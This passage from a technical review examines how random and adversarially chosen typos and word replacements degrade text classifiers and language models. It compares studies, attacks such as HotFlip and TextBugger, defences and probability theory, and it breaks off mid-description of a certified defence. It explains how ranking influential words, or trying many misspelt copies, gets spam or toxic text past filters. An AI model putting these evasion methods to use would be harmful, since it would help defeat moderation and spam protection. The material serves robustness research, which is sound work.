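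Evidence from a third model is weaker. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) turned each token into its own image. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing 10% of characters multiplied an ordinary model's perplexity by 69, and replacing the next 10% multiplied it by 2.5. The image-based model's perplexity grew by 23% to 33% at every step.

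But Yang and colleagues assumed that noise would leave the token boundaries of the clean text unchanged. In practice noise usually moves them, so the test did not expose the image-based model to one of the main effects of noise. They also report that accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell by 0.3 for their model and 0.6 for the ordinary one. These figures are hard to interpret, because a fall of 0.6 would leave the ordinary model well below the 50% expected from guessing.

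### Noise that is easy to recognise

*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) compared kinds of noise by how quickly a model learns to detect them. It found that the easier a kind of noise was to detect, the more it lowered the accuracy of a model that had not trained on it.

Their test for recognition works as follows:

1. Give each training text a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that the label has nothing to do with the content.
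2. Add noise to some of the texts labelled 1, from one in a thousand to all of them.
3. Train a model to predict the labels. The noise is the only useful clue.
4. Test it on new texts labelled 1, with and without noise. The difference in accuracy shows how well the model has learned to recognise the noise.

The researchers combined the results for all the noise levels into one learnability score. They then measured how much each kind of noise lowered the accuracy of the same type of model after ordinary training. The experiment covered four models, including RoBERTa, and eight kinds of noise. On three sets of texts, the rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64, −0.82 and −0.70, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

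For RoBERTa on film reviews, the most learnable noise was "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with digits, as in "t0da4" for "today", with a score of 2.16. Lookalike letters came second with 1.92, and keyboard typos were last with 1.37. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first two are easy to recognise because they strongly affect how the tokeniser divides words. That explanation would fit the other evidence on tokens, but the experiment didn't test it.

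Part of the correlation may instead reflect the number of edits, because noise that alters more of a text should be both easier to notice and more harmful. In the paper's example sentence, leet spelling changes 16 characters, space errors in two places change two, and a keyboard typo changes one. But the number of edits can't explain the whole ranking. Shuffling all the words moves far more characters than leet spelling changes, yet it scored only 1.60 for RoBERTa. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of edits would separate the two explanations.

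Learnability also predicted how much training on a kind of noise would help, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The most harmful kinds were therefore often the easiest to defend against, if the developer knew about them in advance.

### Different traces inside a model

Two kinds of noise can cause similar errors but disturb a model in different ways. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal values of the language model GPT-2, layer by layer, for clean Wikipedia text and for the same text altered with six kinds of noise. Random characters and keyboard typos made the values least similar to those for clean text, while shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text left them comparatively similar.

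Part of that difference comes from the method of comparison, which matches values by token position. A typo can add tokens and shift all the later ones, so the fortieth token of the altered text may belong to a different word from the fortieth token of the clean text. Shuffling avoids this problem outside the shuffled stretch because it keeps the number of tokens the same.

Chan and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which the internal values vary. At higher noise rates, random characters and typos lowered this number in the early layers, while random replacement tokens raised it. This suggests that different kinds of noise are not interchangeable.

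The researchers restored the clean output of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For both random tokens and shuffling, restoring a head tended to help more if the head promotes copying the tokens it attends to. The experiment doesn't prove that copying caused the improvement.

The ranking of the six kinds of noise also depended on the measure. At a nominal rate of 30%, random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens worsened the model's predictions most. The researchers set the rate per character for some kinds and per word or token for others, so only kinds that share a unit can be compared fairly.

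### When the amount is a good summary

Among the kinds of noise Chan and colleagues tested, random characters and keyboard typos both replace single characters, and random words and synonyms both replace whole words. The table gives two measures for GPT-2 at a rate of 30%: the share of the model's output that changed, in edit distance, and its prediction loss, which was 3.92 on clean text.

| Replacement | Change in output | Prediction loss |
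|---|---|---|
| Random character | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Neighbouring key | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random word | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonym | 0.42 | 5.43 |

The two kinds of character-level noise have nearly the same effect, so the amount of noise is a good summary for them. But replacing words with random words raises the prediction loss more than twice as much as replacing them with synonyms. This may be partly because synonyms preserve most of the meaning, and partly because words with no listed synonym may have stayed unchanged.

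Swapped and flipped letters can also have similar effects if the distance counts each swap or flip as one edit. Heigold and colleagues took translation programs trained on clean German text and tested them on text with swaps or flips at 5% of positions. A six-letter word then has an average of about 0.25 swaps or 0.30 flips. The last column shows the BLEU points lost for every 0.1 swaps or flips per word.

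| Program and noise | BLEU, clean | BLEU, noisy | Points lost per 0.1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens, swaps | 31.6 | 19.8 | 4.7 |
| Subword tokens, flips | 31.6 | 16.1 | 5.2 |
| Single letters, swaps | 30.7 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Single letters, flips | 30.7 | 21.7 | 3.0 |

A swap and a flip did almost equal harm to the program with subword tokens, but only when measured by Damerau-Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap as one edit. The program that read single letters lost only about half as much accuracy from the same changes, so a slope measured with one tokeniser doesn't apply to another.

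Altering the same positions can produce different losses, depending on the replacement tokens. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at randomly chosen positions, using either random tokens or tokens that a search had selected to hurt the model. With 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's prediction loss was 8.52 for the random replacements and 11.03 for the selected ones. The selected replacements were also more harmful to the other five models tested.

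A developer who has plotted a model's accuracy against the share of letters randomly changed could use the curve to estimate the effect of keyboard slips on the same model. The estimate should work best if both kinds of noise were about equally common in the training text. The developer would need to measure a new curve for lookalike letters, invisible characters or replaced words, or after changing the tokeniser.

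## Experiments that choose where the edits fall

Most of the experiments so far altered words or letters at random. Someone trying to get a spam message past a filter has no reason to choose them that way. Most attack methods estimate how much each word influences the classifier's answer, then alter the most influential ones. Choosing words this way would barely help an attacker if the loss of accuracy depended mainly on the number of edits.

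### Ranked words and random words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, compared editing the highest-ranked words with editing random ones, with a limit of 30 character edits per text in both cases. They ranked words by how much the classifier's output changed when a word was missing or unreadable, which takes no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Across eight collections of texts, including news, reviews and emails, a classifier that looks up whole words lost an average of 7% of its accuracy when the words were chosen at random, and 68% when they were chosen by the best of four ranking methods. For a classifier that reads single characters, the losses were 11% and 49%.

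The comparison is clearest for spam detection. The emails averaged 190 words, so the limit allowed a typo in about 16% of the words. The word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 67.8% when the words to alter were chosen at random, and to 25.8% when they were chosen by ranking.

On news, random choice lowered accuracy by only about one point. This result is harder to explain, because the texts averaged 41 words and 30 one-letter typos should have damaged about three quarters of the words in each. The random method may have altered fewer words than the limit allowed, in which case the averages overstate the advantage of ranking.

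Gao and colleagues also compared four kinds of typo. Replacing, deleting or inserting a letter had almost the same effect, because the word-based classifier treats every word outside its dictionary as the same unknown word. Swapping two letters did less harm under the same limit on edits because each swap counts as two. The choice of which words to alter affected accuracy a great deal, and more than the kind of typo did. This test supports Eger and Benz's view that the kind of edit matters little.

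*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018), another early attack, also needed few changes. It used a model's internal values to calculate which single-letter changes would increase the model's error most. It fooled a character-based news classifier on more than 90% of texts by altering an average of 4.2% of the characters. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) found that random changes to 10% of the words in film reviews fooled three types of classifier on 0.8% to 2.7% of texts. When their program chose which words to change, it fooled the classifiers on 80% to 95% of texts by changing 4% to 10% of the words. Part of that gap may come from the kind of change, because the program tried five kinds on each word and kept the most harmful one.

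### Random and chosen edits on one scale

None of these early studies used RoBERTa, the model in Eger and Benz's experiment. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested it in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, with both random and chosen edits. Their testing toolkit, RobTest, deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats single characters. They measured the edits by perturbation degree, which is the Levenshtein (edit) distance divided by the number of characters in the original text. For each of 1,000 film reviews from SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative, they made at least 100 altered versions at every degree.

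The table gives the average-case and worst-case accuracy of the smaller of two RoBERTa models, in percent.

| Degree | Random edits, average | Random edits, worst | Chosen edits, average | Chosen edits, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
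| 0.4 | 60.6 | 0.2 | 51.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 48.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |

The reviews in this collection average about 20 words, so a degree of 0.05 means five or six edits per review. At 0.2, there is one edit for every five characters, or roughly one per word.

The average for random edits is some of the best evidence for the linear claim. Up to a degree of 0.2, accuracy falls by 10 to 11 points with each step of 0.1. By then the model has lost about half its margin over the 50% expected from guessing. The curve then flattens, with losses of 8.0, 4.9, 3.7 and 2.5 points over the next four steps. From 0.1 onwards, each step removes about a third of the remaining margin.

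But the straight stretch doesn't appear in every type of text. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on news articles from four topics and on the Jigsaw comments. The next table gives the points of accuracy lost per additional 0.1 of edit distance, again averaged over random edits.

| Increase in degree | Film reviews | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
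| 0.05 to 0.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.9 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

For news and comments, accuracy falls slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The type of model, the kind of noise and the measure of distance are the same in all three columns, so the difference must come from the texts and the task. The news texts are about twice as long as the film reviews and probably contain more words that reveal the answer. That would also fit the plateau that Agarwal and colleagues found in news articles in 2007.

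### The worst of a hundred random versions

At a degree of 0.05, the model correctly classified 90.1% of all randomly altered film reviews. But it classified every version correctly for only 35.5% of the original reviews, even though the edits were not chosen to cause errors. The second figure is lower because each review had a hundred or more versions, and misclassifying one was enough to count the whole review as a failure.

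If each version of a text has a small, independent chance of fooling the classifier, trying more versions quickly raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

| Chance that one version succeeds | 10 versions | 100 versions | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A text that fails on only 0.7% of its versions has an even chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts.

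At 0.05, the edits also affected some reviews more than others. Average accuracy fell by 5.2 points, while the share of reviews classified correctly in every version fell by 59.8 points. If the reviews that the model had already misclassified stayed wrong, the newly vulnerable ones were misclassified in an average of only about 9% of their versions. About a third of the reviews were never misclassified, whereas almost none would have stayed correct across a hundred versions if all had been equally fragile.

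Even at a fixed edit distance, this worst-case accuracy therefore depends on how many versions of each review are tried. Ten versions per review would have given a much higher figure than 35.5%, and a million would probably have given a lower one. For a spam filter, it depends on how many differently misspelt copies a sender can try. The sender doesn't need to know anything about the filter or rank any words, but does need a way to find out which copies arrive.

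### Why chosen edits had the better worst case

To choose the edits, Chen and colleagues hid each word in turn, recorded how much the model's confidence changed, and put the typos in the words with the most influence. At a degree of 0.05, average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 90.1% for random edits. On the random curve, accuracy falls to 71.7% at a degree of about 0.22. At 0.1, chosen edits lowered accuracy to 60.0%, which random edits did only at slightly more than 0.4. One chosen edit therefore lowered accuracy about as much as four random ones. In the news articles and comments, it lowered accuracy as much as two or three.

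In the worst case, the order is reversed, and random edits do more harm than chosen ones. At 0.05, the model classified every version correctly for 66.3% of the reviews with chosen edits, but for only 35.5% with random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the ranking restricts the edits to a few important words. The versions of a review are then similar, and the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. This would explain why the average and the worst case are only 5.4 points apart with chosen edits. Random edits spread the typos over the whole review, so the versions contain many more combinations of typos that could cause an error.

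Both worst-case columns show only the worst version that the program tried. The true worst-case accuracy over all possible typos at that distance can't be higher than the lower of the two figures. A search that ranked the words but also varied the edits more widely might have found harmful versions of many more reviews.

### Damage to the meaning

Accuracy on altered text is a fair measure only if the text still deserves its old label. To check this, Chen and colleagues had three people judge 50 altered texts for each method and degree, all of which had fooled the model. A text counted as valid if a majority agreed that it kept its label and the meaning of the part that determined the label. For typos, the share of valid texts was:

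| Degree | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid texts | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |

The judges saw the original beside the altered text, which makes a damaged sentence easier to understand than it would be alone. The figures for light noise may therefore overstate how readable the altered text is. But the judges saw only texts that had fooled the model, and these may be less readable than the average altered text.

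Up to 0.1, the film reviews remained readable and average accuracy fell in a nearly straight line. By 0.3, however, most of the texts that fooled the model no longer fit their original label or had lost their meaning, so much of the later decline may be unavoidable. This can't explain the collapse in worst-case accuracy, most of which happened at 0.05, where nearly all the texts were valid.

The judges' ratings varied greatly with the kind of edit. At a degree of 0.3, they rated 94% of texts with lookalike characters as still valid, compared with 26% of texts with typos.

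Because heavily altered texts are unreliable, Chen and colleagues condense each curve into a summary score that gives more weight to light noise. They begin with the score at the highest degree and work downwards:

V_t = β V_(t−1) + (1 − β) θ_t

Here θ_t is the score at the current degree, V_(t−1) is the running result from the higher degrees, and β is a number between 0 and 1. They set β to 0.5, so the score at 0.05 gets half the weight, the score at 0.1 a quarter, the score at 0.2 an eighth, and so on. For film reviews, the summary is 82.7 for the average over random edits and 21.4 for the worst case. They write that a smaller β emphasises heavily altered text, but in their formula it emphasises lightly altered text.

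A single number of this kind can't replace the curve. The random average is summarized as 82.7 for film reviews, 83.8 for news and 84.0 for toxic comments. These numbers are almost equal, although accuracy on film reviews starts to fall at once and accuracy on news holds up well until about a tenth of the characters have changed.

### One or two characters, or one word

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested one edit per sentence by trying every possible edit inside words of at least four letters until the classifier's answer changed. For two edits, they kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most and searched the other words for a second.

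| Task for BERT | No edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 89% | 60% | 31% |

Accuracy on sentence pairs falls in a straight line, although this result comes from only 200 examples and three data points. For film reviews, the second edit lowers accuracy by less than half as much as the first. The final accuracy of 24.6% is far below the 50% expected from guessing because an attacker looks for edits that make the answer wrong. Worst-case accuracy can therefore fall to zero.

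Loss of meaning explains little of this drop in accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, and the readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of them. They did so for 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

The harm also depended on the kind of edit, even when the number of edits was the same. Inserting one letter lowered BERT's accuracy on the reviews to 46.2%, replacing one with a letter from a neighbouring key to 54.3%, deleting one to 59.2% and swapping two adjacent letters to 64.1%. The swap did the least damage although it has the largest Levenshtein distance. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce with each kind of edit, because more inputs make it more likely that one of them fools the classifier. If the first and last letters have to stay in place, a seven-letter word such as "triumph"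 allows four swaps and five deletions, but about 150 insertions.

The same reasoning explains why BERT was more fragile than a simpler classifier that looks up whole words. That classifier usually receives a misspelt word as the same unknown word, whichever letter changed. BERT receives different subword tokens for different misspellings, so the tokens affect both how much damage each edit does and how many distinct edits an attacker can choose from. One chosen edit lowered the simpler classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, a loss of 21 points compared with 45 for BERT.

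Replacing a whole word gives an attacker even more options. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tested BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, on news, film reviews and hate speech, with texts averaging between 20 and 43 words. By replacing a single word, they changed the label for 73% to 94% of the texts the classifiers had labelled correctly.

They also measured how harmful an ordinary word is. For each word w in the vocabulary, κ(w) is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label can be changed by replacing one word with w. A classifier's robustness, ρ, is 1 minus the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary. By exhaustive count, BERT's ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews. An average word, even in the most harmful position, therefore changed the label of only about 9% of news texts and 16% of reviews. The most harmful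 0.1% of words changed the label of about 39% of news texts and 49% of reviews.

The share of altered text is the same throughout this comparison, so the differences come entirely from the choice of word. But κ and ρ don't take into account whether the replacement fits the sentence. For the attack, Xu and colleagues required the new text to be similar to the old one, and human judges found that 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered film reviews still fit their original label. These shares are high enough that wrong labels can't explain most of the attack's success.

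Chen and colleagues applied a stricter standard, which also required the decisive part of the text to keep its meaning. With 5% of words replaced, their judges accepted only 44% of texts with synonyms and 46% of texts with words suggested by a language model. Replacing a single word can evidently change a sentence's meaning without changing its label, so success rates for word replacements are less certain than those for a few typos.

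### Defences that leave an attacker fewer options

If an attacker benefits from having many possible edits to choose from, a defence could try to reduce that number. Training on random typos doesn't do that. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on reviews with one random edit each, and its accuracy under one edit chosen by an attacker was 41.0%, lower than the 45.8% without this training. Such training usually helped in the tests with random noise, though.

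Their own defence puts a program in front of BERT to recognise misspelt words. They tried several versions, each with a different way of handling words the program can't identify. One passes these words to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and another replaces them with the neutral word "a".

| Defence | Words wrong after correction | Accuracy under one chosen edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.8% |
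| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 73.0% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 75.0% |

The error rates in the middle column come from a separate test with typos in nearly all the longer words. The neutral word left more errors but protected BERT slightly better, because many different misspellings became the same "a". If only the number of remaining edits mattered, the more accurate corrector would have protected BERT better.

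The neutral-word defence was much weaker against an attacker who could alter more of the text. *Robust Encodings* let the attacker make one edit in every word. A search that tried only a few versions of each word lowered BERT's average accuracy on six tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%. With the defence, accuracy was 35.3%.

The defence in *Robust Encodings* groups words that a typo could make identical. Both "at" and "aunt", for example, can become "aut" with one edit. Before BERT receives the text, the defence replaces each word, misspelled or not, with the most common member of its group. About two thirds of the film reviews then reach BERT in only one possible form, whatever the attacker does. For nearly all the other texts, a computer can check every form, so the measured worst-case accuracy is almost exact. It averaged 71.3% over the six tasks. Accuracy on clean text fell to 76.1% because BERT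 can no longer distinguish some words.

With this defence, worst-case accuracy on each of the six tasks falls as the attacker alters up to four well-chosen words. It then stays level, well above zero, because further typos give the attacker no new way to change an answer.

### Which part of the linear claim survives

The linear claim describes untargeted noise, so attacks can't refute it as a description of the curve's shape. Average accuracy over random edits can fall in a straight line while worst-case accuracy collapses, as RobTest found for film reviews. The average is also the right measure for accidental typos, which people don't place to mislead a classifier.

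An attacker who can rank words by their influence gains more from placing a few edits well than from making twice as many at random. In the film reviews, doubling the random edits from a degree of 0.05 to 0.1 lowered average accuracy by 5.6 points, while keeping the degree at 0.05 but moving the edits to influential words lowered it by 18.4 points. These results count against Eger and Benz's conclusion, drawn from random noise, that an attacker's success depends mainly on altering many characters.

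The amount of editing still matters when the method of choosing edits is fixed. In RobTest, the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell or stayed level with each increase in typos, whether the edits were random or chosen. A second chosen character edit further lowered the accuracy of every undefended classifier that Pruthi and colleagues tested. The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. For one classifier, one type of text and one kind of edit in random positions, the edit distance predicts average accuracy well. At low levels of editing, the loss of accuracy may be nearly proportional to the distance, but the results for news articles and comments show that this needs checking for each type of text.

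It is less clear how much more damage chosen edits do than random ones in current models. The classifiers in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier, and even the 2024 study used BERT and DistilBERT. In Chan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, selected tokens did more harm than random ones in all six models, but the task was text prediction, not classification. There seems to be no published comparison at equal edit distance for the strongest models of late 2026.

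In RobTest, the larger RoBERTa model lost only a little less accuracy than the smaller one to both random and chosen edits. On film reviews with random edits at a degree of 0.05, it scored 92.2%, compared with 90.1% for the smaller model. With chosen edits at the same degree, it scored 75.4%, and random edits again needed a degree of about 0.22, more than four times as high, to lower its accuracy that far.

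## Mathematical reasons for a straight or a bent curve

In RobTest, random typos at first lowered accuracy on film reviews almost in a straight line, while accuracy on news articles changed little at first and then dropped. Elementary probability can produce both shapes from the same noise. The formula, toy classifiers and mixed test set below illustrate this and are not published findings.

### A formula for random noise

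Take a collection of texts with n words each. Let a_k be the average accuracy when the noise corrupts exactly k words per text, averaged over every choice of the k words. If the noise instead corrupts each word independently with probability p, the number of corrupted words varies from text to text. The expected accuracy is then the average of all the a_k, weighted by how likely each k is:

A(p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) a_k

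The sum runs from k = 0 to k = n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. Suppose each further corrupted word costs the same amount of accuracy d, so that a_k = a_0 − dk. The noise corrupts np words on average, so the formula becomes a straight line:

A(p) = a_0 − dnp

The reverse also holds. A curve that is straight all the way from p = 0 to p = 1 requires equal steps from each a_k to the next. Differentiating A(p) gives the slope at any point:

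A′(p) = n Σ C(n−1, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−1−k) (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Here k runs from 0 to n − 1. The slope is n times the average effect of corrupting one more word when the noise has already reached the others at rate p. If later words cost less than earlier ones, the curve levels off, and if they cost more, it steepens. At p = 0 only the first step counts:

A′(0) = n(a_1 − a_0)

Every such curve is smooth, so it looks straight over a small enough range, and the size of that range depends on the length of the text. In a 20-word review, a 5% corruption rate changes one word on average, so a straight line up to that point reflects little more than the accuracy lost to the first corrupted word.

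The slope can change quickly. In Moradi and Samwald's test, the first random change to a question lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 17 points, and each later change lowered it by less than one point. If each question had ten words and every change altered a different word, accuracy would at first fall at a rate of 17 points per 10% of words. Once the noise had reached a tenth of the words, accuracy would be falling at only about 7 points per 10%.

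The formula also explains why attacks can be very effective even when accuracy falls in a straight line under random noise. Because a_1 is an average over positions, the initial slope depends only on the sum of the losses that each word would cause if it alone were corrupted. A text with one word that causes a 20-point loss and 19 that cause none has the same initial slope as a text with 20 words that each cause a one-point loss. With one edit, an attacker who can find the important word gains 20 times as much from the first text as from the second. A straight line is therefore not evidence that the position of an edit is unimportant.

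### Three toy classifiers

The shape of the curve depends on how the evidence for the label is spread over the text. The table gives the probability that enough evidence survives in three simple cases.

| Evidence the classifier needs | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive word | 1 − p | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All of five words | (1 − p)^5 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
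| At least six of eleven interchangeable cues | Sum of binomial terms | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

If a single word decides the label, accuracy falls in a straight line, however many other words the text contains. Corrupting k of n words at random hits the decisive word with probability k/n, so each additional corrupted word lowers accuracy by the same amount. If the classifier needs five words, corrupting any one of them is enough to make its answer wrong, and corrupting the others changes nothing further. The curve therefore starts five times as steeply and then flattens. With eleven cues, the classifier can lose any five and still answer correctly, so the curve starts flat and drops once the noise is likely to destroy more than half of them.

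If one surviving cue out of eleven were enough to classify a text correctly, the plateau in accuracy would be much longer. When each cue is lost independently with probability p, the probability of keeping at least one is 1 − p^11, which is still 0.91 at p = 0.8. This pattern resembles the late drop in accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues found for news articles.

The toy models treat a corrupted word as missing. Real noise can also turn the word into misleading evidence, as when "now" becomes "not", which would make accuracy fall sooner.

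### A mixed test set

A classifier that has lost its evidence can still guess correctly. If S(p) is the probability that the evidence survives and c is the chance level, accuracy is:

c + (1 − c) S(p)

The next table uses a chance level of 50%. The last column gives the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of all three types of text.

| p | One decisive word | Five necessary words | Six of eleven cues | Mixed test set |
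|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| 0.2 | 90.0 | 66.4 | 99.4 | 85.3 |
| 0.3 | 85.0 | 58.4 | 96.1 | 79.8 |
| 0.4 | 80.0 | 53.9 | 87.7 | 73.9 |
| 0.5 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| 0.6 | 70.0 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

Up to p = 0.6, the mixed curve stays within about two points of a straight line. Even without the texts that have one decisive word, accuracy on an equal mix of fragile and redundant texts would stay within about three points of a line over the same range, although no single text would behave that way. The mix declines at a nearly steady rate because the fragile texts account for most of the early losses and the redundant texts for most of the later ones.

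The shape of the curve depends on the mixture of texts. On the mixed set, an experimenter who used Eger and Benz's levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would find successive losses of 15, 18 and 14 points and might well call the trend linear. A collection of mostly redundant texts would show a plateau instead, and accuracy on a collection of mostly fragile texts would fall steeply at the start.

### Random bits and real texts

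Mathematicians have studied a similar problem for Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into one of two answers. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) define the influence of a bit as the share of all inputs on which flipping that bit changes the answer. The sum of the influences is the average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone.

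The notes define noise stability by taking a uniformly random input and making a second version in which each bit is kept with probability ρ and otherwise redrawn at random. The stability is the average product of the answers on the two inputs, with each answer written as 1 or −1. If p = 1 − ρ is the share of bits redrawn, the notes' formulas give the following probabilities, in percent, that the answer stays the same.

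| Bits redrawn | One bit decides | Parity of five bits | Majority of very many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| 20% | 90.0 | 66.4 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 75.0 | 51.6 | 66.7 |
| 80% | 60.0 | 50.0 | 56.4 |

Parity depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even, so all five bits matter. The first two functions give the same values as the first two toys when the chance level is 50%. The majority function's curve starts very steeply instead of with the plateau seen in its toy. Random bits usually produce a nearly tied vote, which a few changes can reverse, whereas the toy starts with eleven cues that all agree.

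A further result in the notes makes this difference more general. The stability of any Boolean function is a weighted sum of powers of ρ:

Stab(ρ) = W_0 + W_1 ρ + W_2 ρ² + … + W_n ρ^n

The weights are never negative, and W_k measures how much the function depends on combinations of k bits. The first power gives a straight line, and every higher power falls fastest at the start. Therefore, no Boolean function can show a plateau followed by a drop when the inputs are uniformly random, although this conclusion is not in the notes. If the two answers are equally common, the line can be exactly straight only when a single bit determines the answer.

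Plateaus in real data must therefore come partly from the texts. News articles repeat clues to one topic, so they resemble the toy model with eleven agreeing cues. A film review that mixes praise and criticism is closer to a tied vote, and a few typos may change its predicted label even though it contains many relevant words.

### Tasks that depend on a few words

*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) adapts sensitivity to language. Replacing a word with a random one often produces nonsense, so the paper uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. A strong classifier, usually RoBERTa, then scores the new sentences from −1 to 1. The variance of these scores is the sensitivity to that word.

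For one of the adjectives in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all the suggested replacements were positive, so the estimated variance was zero. For "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements ranged from "honest" to "bleak", and the estimated variance was about 0.6. The variance describes how uncertain the label would be if noise made the word unreadable. A reader could guess that a missing adjective beside "witty" and "seductive" was positive, but could not safely guess whether the word after "painfully" was.

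Hahn and colleagues also considered groups of words. Block sensitivity is the largest total that can come from dividing the text into groups that don't overlap and adding up their variances. It is roughly the number of separate places where a plausible change could reverse the label. The first review scored 0.93, because the whole phrase of praise had to change at once. The second, which had three such places, scored 1.88.

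Among the 15 tasks, block sensitivity was low for ordinary text classification, below three for most texts, and similarly low for part-of-speech tagging. Averages were highest for tasks that require reasoning about sentences, including RTE, a collection of inference problems. In one RTE example, the first sentence reports that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple and the second states that he worked for Apple. The models found five separate places where a change would break the entailment, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the second sentence.

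Fragile models don't seem to cause the difference between tasks. When people instead of RoBERTa labelled the altered sentences, the new sensitivity estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE, and RTE still had the higher sensitivity. Sentence length doesn't explain the difference either, because in simple text classification sensitivity rose with length only among very short sentences and then levelled off.

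On this evidence, inference should usually lose accuracy sooner than topic classification as random noise increases. But Hahn and colleagues didn't add typos or measure degradation curves, and their 15 tasks didn't include the Stanford inference data or the Jigsaw comments that Eger and Benz used. Their replacements can also change the correct label, whereas noise is supposed to preserve it. Sensitivity therefore describes how much information loss a task can tolerate, while the curve also depends on how much the classifier can recover from a damaged word.

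In language models, a few tokens account for much of the influence. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) examined inputs of 256 tokens to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. In each case, 5 to 10 tokens had at least a tenth of the total influence apiece, so together they had at least half of it. Every token had some effect, but the first and last were consistently the most influential.

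Such concentration would make a fairly straight average curve more likely, because random noise usually misses the few tokens that matter. It would also help an attacker who can find those tokens. The link to typos is indirect, since Haris and colleagues measured how the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a token, whereas a typo replaces the token altogether.

The design of the models may also favour low sensitivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are biased towards low-sensitivity functions before training. For sufficiently long inputs, there are always some strings on which no single change alters the answer. In experiments, the bias persisted after training, but it is a poor guide to what a trained model can do on short inputs. The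 theory predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn a function called FIRST, yet they learned it at practical lengths.

### Proof by deleting words

Calculations of average accuracy can't guarantee that a particular answer will survive. *CERT-ED* provides such a guarantee, with 95% confidence, by deliberately deleting most of the text. With a deletion rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The program makes 1,000 copies of the text and deletes each word of each copy with probability 0.9. A RoBERTa classifier trained on such fragments labels every copy, and the most common label is the prediction.
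2. It uses 4,000 copies to estimate how far the winning label leads the runner-up, with a cautious allowance for sampling error.
3. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability 0.9^r, the deletions remove all the replaced words, and nothing in the copy reveals that the text was altered. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − 0.9^r, can change their votes.
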